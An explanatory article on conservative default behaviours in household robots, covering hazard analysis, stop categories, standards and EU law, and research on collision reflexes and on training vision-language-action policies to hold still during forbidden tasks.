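# Conservative default actions in household robots and their cost in completed tasks

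## What a conservative default is and what it costs

A conservative default is a preset cautious behaviour that a robot adopts when a stated risk condition holds. A household robot might slow down, hold still, put an object down, ask a person or refuse the job. Factory machines have had such fallbacks for decades, which often just cut the power. Fallbacks in a home can rarely be that simple. The cautious act can itself hurt someone, and a robot that resorts to it too readily leaves housework unfinished.

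Suppose a robot is carrying a pot of hot soup from the stove to the table while a small child plays on the kitchen floor. If it keeps going, the child may run into its legs and be scalded. Slowing down gives both of them more time to react, but the robot then carries the pot for longer. If it stops suddenly, the soup may spill, and the child can still pull at the robot while it holds the pot. It could put the pot down, but it would need to choose somewhere she can't reach, such as the back of the counter rather than the edge of a low table. It could ask an adult to take the child out of the room, but only if one is within earshot, and it would have to do something with the pot while it waits. It would have the same problem while waiting for a remote operator. Every option carries some risk, and several leave the soup undelivered.

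### Hazard, risk and the two kinds of error

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property. The pot is a hazard as long as the soup is hot, whether or not anyone is near it. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. In *Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots using an Active Integrated Approach*, Ertle, Voos and Söffker multiply severity by probability, with both on a scale from 0 to 1 and a severity of 1 for the worst possible accident. They assign risk to situations, not actions. An action takes the robot into a new situation with its own risk, so comparing carrying on with putting the pot down means comparing the situations that each would lead to.

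Suppose a serious scald has severity 0.8 and walking past the child has a 2% chance of causing one. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. If a sudden stop has a 5% chance of causing a splash with severity 0.2, its risk is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Putting the pot at the back of the counter still means turning round with it. If that has a 0.5% chance of causing the serious scald, the risk is 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004. Putting the pot down is therefore the safest option, but the formula doesn't account for the meal going unserved.

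In this tradition, a system is safe if its risks stay at an acceptable level. Ertle and colleagues take this definition from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. A safe state is therefore one the robot can stay in without unacceptable risk to people or property. An empty-handed robot on wheels is usually in a safe state as soon as it stands still. Standing still is not enough for a robot holding soup over a child, or for a two-legged robot that falls over when its power goes off.

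The trigger is the condition that switches the robot from its task to the conservative default. For the soup, it might be "a person under 1.2 metres tall within two metres of a load hotter than 50 °C" (an invented rule). Where the default is a stop, it is a protective stop if the robot's safety system starts it and an emergency stop if a person starts it by hand, usually with a button. Work can resume in an orderly way after a protective stop.

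A robot's stop button is not always an emergency stop. Stretch 4, a wheeled research robot with a telescoping arm, has a "runstop" button on its head. Tapping it pauses the joints, and holding it for more than two seconds lets them move again. The manufacturer, Hello Robot, warns in its *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* that the runstop is not equivalent to the emergency stop on industrial equipment and does not guarantee safety. Stretch's lift, its strongest joint, also enters a safety mode automatically when the force on it passes a threshold, which is closer to a protective stop.

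A trigger can go wrong in two ways. A false activation occurs when the robot takes the default action even though continuing would have been safe. For example, it mistakes a large doll for a child and puts the pot down, and lunch gets cold. A missed hazard occurs when the robot does not take the default action and continuing leads to harm, perhaps because a child was sitting behind the kitchen island, out of the cameras' view. Making the trigger more sensitive generally reduces missed hazards but increases false activations, unless the robot's perception also improves.

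Ertle and colleagues accept false activations on purpose. One of their safety rules treats any plastic object close to a strong heat source as dangerous. They grant that this is not always true, but their robot would keep plastic and heat apart unless someone had added an exception. Without one, for example, it could not stir a pan with a plastic spatula. They also grade the danger by distance, with the risk falling linearly from hazardous when plastic touches a hot stove to safe when it is 50 cm away. Someone still has to choose the level of risk at which the robot turns back.

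Missed hazards are easier to count than false activations. A missed hazard results in a burn, or at least a near miss. After a false activation, nobody can be quite sure it was false, because the robot did not continue and show whether harm would have followed. A default can also activate as its designers intended and still go badly. In June 2026, a humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics walked on stage at a trade show with a tray of Qualcomm equipment and fell over backwards. Inc. Russia reported that Qualcomm attributed the fall to a lost connection, which had triggered a safe-fall mode.

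### Three layers at which caution can act

A home robot's control system can be divided into three layers. The top layer is a planner, now often a large language model, that interprets the instruction ("bring the soup to the table") and breaks it into steps. Caution at this level can mean refusing, asking first, or adding a step such as waiting until a child has left the room.

The task policy sits below the planner and is the software that chooses the robot's movements to finish the task. In many recent robots it is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Developers train it largely on recordings of people doing the task or steering a robot through it. It may contain no explicit rule about children or hot liquids. Its caution would show in how the robot moves, such as walking more slowly or keeping farther from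 the child.

The low-level controller turns the chosen movements into motor commands. It can use safety-rated sensors, whose reliability the manufacturer has demonstrated to a recognised standard. This layer can quickly limit speed and force or stop the robot, but it typically works with distances, forces and tilt and does not identify substances such as soup. Stretch, for instance, limits motor torque in its firmware and restricts fast driving while its lift is high, since a raised lift makes the robot easier to topple.

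Ertle and colleagues built a version of this lowest safeguard on a small wheeled robot. The main computer sends a regular "heartbeat" signal to a separate circuit board with its own batteries. If the robot's collision avoidance starts to respond slowly, the heartbeat slows too, and a safety component that monitors it can reduce the robot's speed. If the heartbeat stops, the board cuts power to the drive motors. Once the signal returns, the robot can move only after both an analogue circuit and the board's software have released the motors, which takes the circuit under a second and the software ten seconds. Ertle and colleagues liken the cut-off to an emergency stop, but by the definitions above it is a protective stop, since no person starts it. It has the great merit of still working when everything above it has crashed, but it would cut the power in the same way even if the robot were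 carrying a full pot.

Besides that board, their design uses the planning and execution layers to limit risk. The planning layer may only produce plans whose predicted situations stay below the accepted risk, and the execution layer searches for the best available movement within limits that the risk assessment sets.

One reason to build caution into more than one level of a robot's control system is that the higher levels can be slow. In January 2026 the American company 1X presented a model for its humanoid home robot, NEO, that generates a short video of how a task should look and then converts the video into movements. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the robot, reports that the model needed twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of movement. A toddler can cross a kitchen in less than twelve seconds. Newer models may well be faster, but the reaction to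 a child suddenly running in has to come from a lower level, even though the knowledge that soup is hot and that children run is mostly available at a higher one.

### Why a home is harder than a factory

A stationary robot arm in a factory can be made safe simply by putting it in a cage that keeps people out. Ertle and colleagues point out that this does not work for robots that move among people. Such a robot may have to touch someone to help them, and it can also do harm without touching anyone, for example by delivering a medicine that a person has requested. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, similarly contrasts industrial cells, which rely on barriers and strict procedures, with shared spaces such as homes, where the robot has to respond continuously to what people do. Even workplaces are only now beginning to remove the barriers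 around humanoids. According to Inc. Russia, Agility Robotics' older models needed barriers, but the company claims that its new warehouse robot, Digit 5, can work safely close to people.

A factory can also train its staff and keep everyone else away from the machines, but a household has children, pets and guests, most of them untrained. Hello Robot's rules for Stretch illustrate how much supervision a capable robot can need. An experienced researcher must watch it at all times, ready to stop it. It must stay three metres from stairs and must not hold sharp objects, and users must keep it away from liquids and hot surfaces. These rules exclude the soup errand, and the company states that Stretch lacks the certifications needed for consumers to use it at home.

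The objects in a home also change from day to day, so designers cannot list every hazard in advance. Ertle and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to foresee every interaction between a robot and its surroundings at design time. Their example is a small wheeled robot that seems harmless but could fall down the stairs onto someone.

When a factory robot stops, a technician can clear the fault and restart it, but a home has nobody on duty to do this. A robot that stops in a kitchen at ten in the morning may stand there until the family comes home, still holding whatever it had picked up.

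### Home robots in late 2026

Household robots are still mostly vacuum cleaners and other machines that do one job. A conservative default is nearly trivial for them, because a low, slow machine that carries nothing hot can stop almost anywhere. Humanoids are a far smaller market. The International Federation of Robotics put worldwide sales of full-size humanoids in 2025 at about 7,000, and many buyers wanted them for training data, Inc. Russia reported.

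NEO is the best-known attempt to sell one to households. It stands 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Pre-orders opened in October 2025, and in *NEO Factory* (2026), a post of 30 April, 1X claimed that customers had booked a year's production of 10,000 robots in five days, though booking required only a refundable $200 deposit. 1X also promised the first customer deliveries during 2026, with some buyers waiting longer, and said the robots then leaving the factory were going first to its own staff for testing, including in their homes. Later in the year the target was December, and 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. In autumn 2026 the start of deliveries had still not been confirmed, according to Dagens PS's *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga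 för 89 miljoner*. So there is probably no record yet of how NEO behaves with ordinary customers, and no independent count of how often its cautious behaviours occur.

Journalists have seen only modest performances from NEO, and those are now a year old. When the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with the robot in October 2025, a person in a virtual-reality headset steered it and it completed no tasks on its own, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Even under remote control, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher in an early press trial, Smartmania reports. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has since promised that NEO will do most tasks by itself later in 2026, but concedes that the quality will not be great at first. Tau Robotics already sends humanoids to clean flats in San Francisco at $30 for a session of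 up to an hour, with a trained operator controlling each one remotely, according to ekriti.gr's *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα*.

According to Smartmania, 1X will block its NEO robot from cooking entirely at the start, the most restrictive default possible for a task such as making soup. After a demonstration in which a remotely operated prototype cooked a steak, Sleeper (2024) wrote for the company in *Cooking With NEO Beta and Nick DiGiovanni* that the first users would not get cooking straight away, because 1X wanted NEO to gain experience with safer tasks before it handled sharp or hot objects. That seems a sensible choice for a new machine because it removes the risk of the robot scalding anyone at the stove, but it also means the robot completes no cooking tasks.

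### What caution costs

The most obvious drawback of a conservative default is that some tasks do not get done. The usual measure is the completion rate, the share of permitted tasks that the robot finishes. Because this rate counts only permitted tasks, a manufacturer that blocks cooking removes it from the count and may even raise the rate. The underlying fault is called over-conservatism, which means restricting or refusing a task that the robot could have done safely as asked. Whether a particular block is over-conservative depends on what the robot could have done, which is hard to establish for a task the robot is never allowed to try.

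Delay is milder but more frequent. 1X's product page for NEO lists a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. At that speed, a six-metre trip from stove to table would take a little over four seconds. At a quarter of that speed, it would take about 17. A single 13-second delay is unlikely to bother anyone, but a robot that slows down whenever a person is in the room will be slow for most of the day in a busy household.

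When the robot asks instead of acting, it takes up somebody's attention. One question about the soup is reasonable, but if a parent has to answer four, carrying the pot themselves would be about as easy.

If the person who answers is a remote employee, the household also loses privacy. Euronews (2025) noted that a company representative may need to look into the home through NEO's cameras for the robot to do its chores. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and to let owners mark rooms as off limits. Smartmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it. Images from household robots have leaked before. In 2020, development versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of testers, who had consented to the data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela who were labelling the images shared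 some of them in closed groups on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet.

Finally, a conservative default takes some control away from the owner. The robot may refuse a task, or put the pot down halfway and wait, even when the owner has checked the kitchen and judged it safe. Letting the owner overrule the robot brings back some of the risk the default was meant to remove. Hello Robot ships Stretch with conservative limits on speed and force, but the platform is open, so users can lift them at their own risk.

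## Deciding which household situations are high-risk

Every conservative default takes time or attention, or leaves work unfinished, so designers need a way to decide which situations call for one. Safety engineers use a hazard analysis, which starts with everything the robot might do and reserves defaults for the much shorter list of risks that a better design can't remove.

### From a list of tasks to the risk that remains

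The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is revising ISO 13482, its safety standard for robots that work around people outside industry. The draft it put to a vote in 2024, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, follows roughly the steps below.

The analysis begins by listing the robot's tasks and their foreseeable misuse, meaning what people will predictably do regardless of the manual. For example, a parent may fill the soup pot to the brim, or a child may hang on the robot's arm or give it orders. This list can't be complete for a general-purpose robot. According to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, 1X wants NEO's new hands to do virtually anything human hands can do. Designers would probably have to group tasks by what the robot is holding and who is nearby.

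The next step is to identify the hazards of each task. Hot soup can scald someone, the pot can land on a foot, and a spill can make the floor slippery. The draft lists significant hazards in an annex, and its chapters cover hazards including extreme temperatures, collisions, instability while carrying loads and the robot's own autonomous decisions. It deals mainly with human safety, so a manufacturer that also wants to prevent property damage, such as a stained carpet, has to add those hazards itself.

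The designers then rate each hazard. The draft uses the severity of the harm, the probability that it occurs and the possibility of avoiding it. Exposure, which is how often and how long people are near the hazard, feeds into the probability. In an example with invented figures, a robot carries soup twice a day and passes close to someone on about 180 trips a year. If it bumps into that person on one in a thousand of those trips, there will be an average of 0.18 bumps a year. An adult might step back in time on nine occasions out of ten, which leaves 0.018 scalds a year, or about one every 55 years. With the same robot behavior, a toddler might get away only once in ten, which leaves 0.16 scalds a year, or about one every six years.

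The designers then ask what to do about the risk. For most hazards, the draft puts inherently safe design first, then safeguards, then information for use. A lid that locks onto the pot is inherently safe design. If it prevents nine scalds in ten, the toddler's risk falls to about one scald in 60 years, and each trip takes a few seconds longer. Speed limits, sensors and stops are safeguards, and so are conservative defaults. Warnings, such as Hello Robot's instruction to keep Stretch away from hot surfaces, come last because they only work if people read and obey them.

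Some risk remains even with the lid on, since the robot could drop the whole pot or the child could pull it down. The default should therefore apply only when the pot is hot and a child can reach it, not when the robot is carrying the same pot, cold and empty, to the sink.

### Why a light, soft or weak robot needs fewer defaults

The energy a robot carries into a collision is half its mass times the square of its speed. NEO weighs 30 kg, so at its listed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second it carries about 29 joules. A robot twice as heavy would carry 59 joules at that speed, and would have to slow to about one metre per second to carry 29. Padding also softens a collision by making the impact last longer and spreading the force over more skin. Merritt (2026) describes NEO as soft-bodied and slow-moving. If an ordinary bump does no harm, the robot does not need to stop whenever someone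 steps in front of it.

Harm is easier to avoid when a robot is weak, because its gripper can't crush a finger and a person can push its arm away. The 2024 draft has a separate category for wearable robots that the wearer can overpower.

A light robot can still be strong. IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Designed to Automate Home Chores* reported that an earlier NEO could lift 154 pounds (70 kg), more than twice its own weight, carry 44 pounds (20 kg) and run at 7.5 miles an hour. At that speed, a 30 kg robot has about 169 joules of kinetic energy, nearly six times as much as when it walks. If the motors can do this, the robot's gentleness depends on limits in its control system, and the designers have to consider what happens when those limits fail.

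A light, soft body does little to reduce the danger from what a robot is carrying. Soup scalds just as badly when a soft robot spills it, and a knife needs very little force to cut. A light robot may even be worse for carrying these things, because a child can pull it over more easily.

### Soup, knives and medicine

The table below applies the analysis to three errands. Its entries are judgements made for illustration and do not come from injury statistics.

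| Task | Who can be hurt, and how badly | What design can remove | Observable fact that makes it high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying hot soup | A small child near the path: a severe scald. An adult: usually a smaller burn | Most spills, with a locking lid | The pot is hot and a child can reach it or the robot |
| Unloading knives | Anyone reaching into the same space: a cut, sometimes a deep one. A child who finds the knife later: the same | Loose blades, with sheaths or a covered rack | A bare blade is in the gripper and a person is within arm's length, or the knife is going somewhere a child can reach |
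| Fetching medicine | Whoever takes it: anything from no effect to death, depending on the drug and the dose | Most mix-ups, with a locked dispenser that a carer fills | The packet does not match the patient's list, the patient has already had the dose, or someone else is asking |

The soup is no longer a hazard once the pot is out of reach and has cooled, but a knife can hurt someone hours after the robot has left the room. Ishii, Chikhalikar and colleagues note in *Context-Aware Risk Estimation in Home Environments* (2025) that a knife on a counter is not inherently dangerous but becomes so if it lies near the edge or within a child's reach. The robot therefore has to consider where it leaves the knife as well as who is nearby at the time.

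When a robot handles medicine, its camera may show nothing wrong even as it moves slowly, touches nobody and hands over the wrong pills. To catch the error, the robot needs a record of prescriptions and doses, so "observable" here means that the robot can look up the information. Caution can also do harm, since a false activation may leave a patient without a drug they need.

### Task bans, physical limits and context rules

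A manufacturer can turn such an analysis into rules in several ways. The simplest is to ban a whole class of tasks, as 1X plans to do with cooking when NEO launches. The robot can check a ban before it moves, without having to spot a child behind the kitchen island. But a ban doesn't address hazards within permitted tasks, such as someone slipping on a floor that got wet while the robot watered the plants.

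It can also be unclear which chores a ban covers. 1X wants NEO to start without handling sharp objects too, and press reports give little detail on what it will block besides cooking. Yet Merritt lists unloading the dishwasher among the chores NEO can do, and most dishwashers contain knives. 1X could ban the chore, which would be a large loss, or have the robot leave the knives in the basket. The second option is already a rule about context, because the robot has to recognise knives.

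Physical limits restrict how fast the robot moves, how hard it pushes and how close it comes to people. They suit the low-level controller, which can measure all three. They work well against bumps and crushed fingers, but a robot that stays within every limit can still tip soup over someone or deliver the wrong pills. They rarely prevent a task outright, although a tight force limit rules out heavy loads and a distance limit rules out helping someone out of a chair.

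Context rules apply to combinations. A towel is harmless and a lit stove is normal, but a towel beside a lit stove may catch fire. Ertle and colleagues' rule about plastic near heat is another example. These rules match the facts in the table most closely and should block the least work, provided the robot recognises the objects, their state and the people nearby. They miss anything the robot fails to recognise and any combination nobody thought of.

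Suppose a household gives its robot 100 errands in a week. Of these, 30 involve heat, blades or medicine, but only 6 of those 30 are dangerous at the time.

- A ban on all three classes removes 30 errands, 24 of which would have been safe.
- Physical limits remove none. If someone is in the room for 60 errands and slowing down adds 13 seconds to each, they cost 13 minutes over the week.
- A perfect context rule interrupts 6 errands. If it also fires by mistake on one in ten of the other 94, it interrupts about 15, which is still half as many as the ban.

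The context rule looks best with these figures, but if it missed two of the six dangerous errands, the household might well prefer the ban. A sensible arrangement would keep physical limits on at all times, use context rules where the robot's perception has proved good enough, and ban only the tasks where it has not.

### Deriving context rules from accident reports

A home contains too many pairs of objects for anyone to write a rule for each. In the August 2025 study mentioned above, Ishii and colleagues at Tohoku University tried to derive the risky pairs from a Japanese government database of about 400,000 accident reports.

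Each object has a score for cuts, fires and falls, which is the fraction of reports mentioning the object that describe that type of accident. Heaters appear in 3,828 reports, 651 of them about fires, so a heater's fire score is about 0.17. Scores for pairs use the reports that mention both objects. A towel and a heater appear together in 13 reports, 7 of them about fires. Adding a small number to each count keeps small counts from producing extreme scores. With the settings from the worked example, the pair's fire score is (7 + 1) / (13 + 3) = 0.5.

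These scores don't account for exposure. The 7 in 13 covers only how accidents with towels and heaters turned out, so it leaves out the towels that hang near heaters for years without incident. It doesn't measure severity either.

The system then identifies the objects in a depth-camera image and passes risk from riskier objects to safer ones. A towel's fire score rises when it is near a heater, while the heater's score does not rise because of the towel. For each object, the algorithm calculates:

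increase in score = Σ w × (neighbour's score − own score) / Σ w

where w = pair score × (1 − distance)

The sums cover every connected neighbour with a higher score, and distance runs from 0 to 1. If the heater is the towel's only riskier neighbour, the division cancels out w, and the towel takes on the heater's full score even if it hangs at the far end of the room. Distance matters only when the towel has several riskier neighbours. After each round, the algorithm rescales all the scores so that the riskiest object in the room gets 1 and the safest gets 0. The scores therefore rank the objects in a room but don't show whether the room is dangerous at all, which a trigger must depend on.

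To test the method, Ishii and colleagues took 20 still images of rooms from a public dataset and asked 14 people whether they saw a risk in each, and if so, what type and where. The majority's view counted as the right answer. In 75% of cases, presumably 15 of the 20 images, the algorithm agreed with the majority about whether a risk was present. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

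The test was also easier than judging risk in a real kitchen. For each image, the researchers used only the risk map for the type of accident that people had named, and a robot would not be told the type in advance. The test also measured agreement with 14 people's impressions, not how well the maps predict accidents. No robot took part, though the team plans a trial with one.

Passing risk between objects helped most with cuts. In a scene from a shorter version of the study, by Ishii, Ravankar and colleagues in *Towards Safer Homes*, a broad area of a table with scissors on it scored high before this step, and only the scissors did afterwards. Results for fires and trips improved less. The researchers think this is probably because the system detects which objects are present but not what state they are in. It can't distinguish a lit stove from a cold one, so a robot relying on it would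 either miss lit stoves or treat every kitchen towel as a fire risk.

The detector also caused false alarms by picking out harmless objects such as blankets and giving each a score. The database links blankets to seven cuts, and Ishii and colleagues suspect indirect causes such as needles left in the fabric. They suggest ignoring objects that account for a tiny share of accidents, for example under 0.5%.

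The system does not account for people, although the researchers acknowledge that many hazards matter only when someone is nearby. It has no score for scalds, so it could not handle the soup errand. For now, the method looks more useful for suggesting rules for engineers to check than for triggering a robot's caution directly.

### What the standards and EU law require

The edition of ISO 13482 that the revision will replace, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers safe design, protective measures and information for use. It names mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. A robot carrying soup would count as a mobile servant robot. ISO confirmed the standard without changes in 2020. According to *Robotics*, a proposal for the revision on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the first edition's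 drafters had little real-world experience to draw on, paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types of robot, and set some requirements that were hard to meet with the parts on the market.

The 2024 draft no longer covers robots that carry people, and it adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. It excludes toys, robots faster than 20 km/h and cleaning robots that have their own standards, but a robot with several uses is covered if one of those uses is. A humanoid that also vacuums would therefore still have to meet it. The draft also refers designers to data on the human body and on how fast people approach machines, with a note that they must consider whether the figures fit the robot's users, especially children and elderly people. That note matters for the soup errand because a figure based on adult factory workers could be badly wrong for a toddler.

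In mid-2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was a final draft awaiting approval. The testing company Intertek already calls it "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, which suggests that the industry expects publication in 2026.

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticises the revision for setting no limits, proposing no testing methods and including no means of enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together. The criticism about testing seems a little harsh, since the 2024 draft has annexes with example test methods for braking distance and for boarding lifts. But neither method would show whether a robot recognises that a child is too close to a hot pot. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots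 in Everyday Life* also found that the standards lag behind the technology.

Companies follow standards voluntarily, but Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that they have to comply once customers or regulators ask for certification. She expects a separate standard for self-balancing industrial robots around May 2028.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from January 2027. An annex to the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 matches the standard's clauses to the Regulation's essential requirements, to help manufacturers show compliance. But the Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they already fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner clearly fits this exclusion. A humanoid that carries soup and fetches medicine is harder to classify, because it does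 housework and has a radio link but can do far more damage than a washing machine. If it counts as an appliance, its manufacturer does not have to follow the Regulation but must still meet the general safety requirements in the low-voltage or radio equipment rules.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) has no such exclusion for appliances. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective robot does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts judging whether a robot is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to take the list of foreseeable misuse seriously. The directive may also make manufacturers too conservative, because they can owe compensation if a robot scalds someone but not if it declines to carry lunch.

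## Choosing the cautious action for the robot's state

A hazard analysis shows when a robot should interrupt its task, but not what it should do instead. Most machines should stop, but stopping a household robot is safe only in some states. The risks of stopping differ for an arm above an empty table, a hand holding a full pot, a humanoid in mid-stride, and a robot that has just lit the stove. In each case, the robot could cut power to its motors, brake and hold its position, retreat, put down what it is holding, or finish the step it has begun.

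### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and the moving parts coast, fall or are stopped by a mechanical brake. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until they have brought the machine to a controlled standstill, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled standstill, but leaves the power on so that the motors can hold a position.

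A category 0 stop needs very little to work, and the separate circuit board that Ertle and colleagues built performs this kind of stop. Categories 1 and 2 need working motors and at least part of the control system, which is a problem if the fault lies in those parts. Category 2 also leaves the motors powered next to a person, so industrial robots combine it with a safety function that cuts the power if the robot moves. Hoffmann's lecture slides, *Humanoid robots* (2024), list this "safety-rated monitored stop" among four ways for people and robots to work together.

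An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and both end with the power off. If the robot's gripper needs power to stay closed, a parent who presses the button while the robot is carrying soup will make it drop the soup.

### An arm above an empty table

Braking and holding is the obvious choice for an empty-handed arm above a table. Cutting the power works just as well if the joints have brakes that clamp when the current fails. An arm without brakes falls after either a motor fault or an emergency stop, so *Failing Gracefully*, a paper on household robots that break down, simulates both as the same total shutdown. In its simulator, an arm collapses onto a table after its shoulder joint shuts down. Retreating gains an empty-handed arm little and adds a movement that people nearby may not expect. The arm has nothing to put down, and it can finish the step later.

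Holding position is no longer the cautious action if the arm has trapped someone's hand against the table, because the arm keeps pressing. In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues studied what an arm should do just after an unexpected collision. The initial impact is too fast for the controller to soften, so its force depends mainly on the robot's speed and effective mass. But the controller can influence what happens next, and they point out that most real injuries, and especially deaths, come from the crushing that follows the impact.

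The team compared ten reflexes on a real arm, driving it at about 0.23 metres per second into a device that mimics a human hand. Some reflexes brake the arm, some make it yield, and others pull it back a few centimetres. In one of the yielding reflexes, called zero-g, the motors support only the arm's own weight, so a trapped person can push it away. The researchers also let the arm hit an obstacle above it and measured how hard its reaction drove it into a simulated hand below.

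Stopping and zero-g, which lets the arm float, did best. A stopped arm is unlikely to hit anything else but can keep someone trapped, while a floating arm releases them but may drift into something. Four of the ten reflexes broke the team's limits. One yielding reflex moved the arm away so fast that the arm exceeded its own limits and shut down with an error, and two that pulled back moved slightly too fast. A sensible rule would be to stop after a collision with someone who can move away, and to yield when the person is trapped. The robot has to identify which of these has happened, and Vorndamme and colleagues assume that it does. They also assume one person and one contact at a time, and they set some limits from experience because injury data were missing. Stopping is still the only standardised reaction, and they report that the alternatives have not been used outside the laboratory.

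One of the ten reflexes, a hybrid, would suit a robot holding an open container because it lets the arm float in any direction but locks the hand's orientation. A softer version of zero-g tilted the hand beyond the 10-degree limit, while the hybrid kept it almost level. The container in the team's example held screws, so they set no special limit on acceleration to prevent spills, and soup might still slop out of a level pot. The arm's controller would also need the pot's weight, or the arm would sink instead of floating.

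### A hand holding a full pot

Cutting the power is the worst option when the robot is carrying a full pot of soup. Even if the gripper locks, an arm without brakes sags and tips the soup out. Braking and holding position keeps the pot in the air, but the soup continues to move. Under steady braking, the slope of its surface equals the deceleration divided by gravitational acceleration.

Suppose the pot is 24 cm across and the robot is walking at 1.4 metres per second. The speed is NEO's, and the other figures are invented. Stopping within half a metre takes a deceleration of about 2 m/s² and raises the soup about 2.4 cm at the front rim. Stopping within 10 cm takes 9.8 m/s² and raises it 12 cm, which would throw much of it forwards, towards the child. At a quarter of the speed, the same 10 cm stop raises the soup by less than a centimetre. Sloshing would raise the first wave above these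 figures in each case. Slowing down as soon as the child comes into view therefore lets the robot stop safely within a short distance later.

Retreating takes the soup away from the child, but the robot then has to reverse with a full pot, perhaps towards someone behind it. Putting the pot down is better if a nearby surface is out of the child's reach. Sometimes this also finishes the step. If the pot is 20 cm from the back of the counter when the child runs in, the robot should put it there.

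The route determines which of these options the robot has. *Failing Gracefully*, which also uses a robot with a bowl of hot soup as an example, proposes choosing the route with the lowest total of:

cost of each movement + w × Σ (probability of harm × severity)

The probability is the chance that the robot, its load or the load's contents would harm a particular person or object if the robot failed at that moment. The weight w sets how much this counts against speed. In an invented example, the direct route takes six seconds, and for two of them a dropped pot would have a 30% chance of hitting the child, with severity 0.8. Counting once per second gives 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48. A detour round the kitchen island takes nine seconds and never brings the pot near the child. If each second of movement adds 1 to a route's penalty, the detour has the lower penalty when w × 0.48 is more than 3, or w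 is above about 6. Because the probability assumes a failure, w also has to reflect how rare failures are. If w is too high, the robot will take unnecessary detours around people.

### Teaching a learned policy to hold

An engineer can write "hold still" as a short script. But many newer robots get their movements from a vision-language-action model (VLA), and training a VLA to avoid a task doesn't guarantee that it will stop one already under way. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation, using a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT and LIBERO, a collection of tabletop tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack or switching on a stove.

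The researchers retrained the VLA with several existing methods to avoid one task, and most of the resulting policies did avoid it when they started from the beginning. Then they let the original policy begin the task and handed control to the retrained one, either ten control steps after the gripper began to close or halfway between that point and completion. One method had trained the policy to return the arm to its home position. This policy never lit the stove from a normal start, but it did in 97.5% of runs after the early handover and in all runs after the later one. It probably continued because its training examples for the stove ended before the arm touched the knob. With the bottle, it never finished the task, but 65% of the later handovers led to a physical incident, a category that includes drops and falling objects, so retreating was a poor choice once the bottle was in the gripper.

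The proposed method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), gives the policy an example of what to do instead at every stage of the forbidden task. It takes recordings of that task and changes only the movements, keeping the camera images, the robot's readings of its own position and the instruction. The policy predicts eight movements at a time, each made up of six numbers for the arm and one for the gripper. SAFI replaces the six arm numbers with a command for no motion and repeats the first gripper command for all eight movements, so the gripper stays open or closed as it was.

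The command for no motion is not simply 0, because the policy works with numbers scaled to the range of movement in its training data:

h = 2 × (0 − low) / (high − low) − 1

Low and high are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded movement. With invented values of −2 cm and 6 cm, h would be −0.5, and a policy that output 0 would move the arm 2 cm at every step.

Training then minimises the sum of two errors with equal weight:

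total loss = fallback loss + retain loss

Both losses measure the average absolute difference between the policy's predictions and their targets. The fallback loss uses the holding targets for the forbidden task, and the retain loss uses the original movements for the permitted tasks. Training took about 12 minutes per forbidden task.

After a handover, SAFI cut the forbidden task's average completion rate across three groups of tasks from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded incidents. With the home-return method, the rate was 11.6%, and incidents occurred in 4.1% of runs. The table gives the results for two of the groups: Spatial, which varies where things are, and Object, which varies what the robot handles.

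| Training | Forbidden task finished after handover (Spatial / Object) | Permitted tasks completed (Spatial / Object) |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.2% / 94.2% |
| Retain loss only | 99.7% / 100.0% | 98.3% / 96.7% |
| Fallback loss only | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Both, with holding targets only from before the gripper closes | 100.0% / 98.7% | 98.9% / 93.1% |
| Full SAFI | 3.4% / 0.3% | 96.9% / 93.1% |

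With the fallback loss alone, the policy completed no permitted tasks. Adding the retain loss prevents this, and completion is only one to two percentage points lower than with the original policy. The fourth row is perhaps the most useful for designers. It shows that a policy trained on examples of holding only from before it picks anything up will finish the forbidden task almost every time once it has the object. When the team spread the same number of holding examples over the whole task, completion of the forbidden task fell to 0.6% in both groups.

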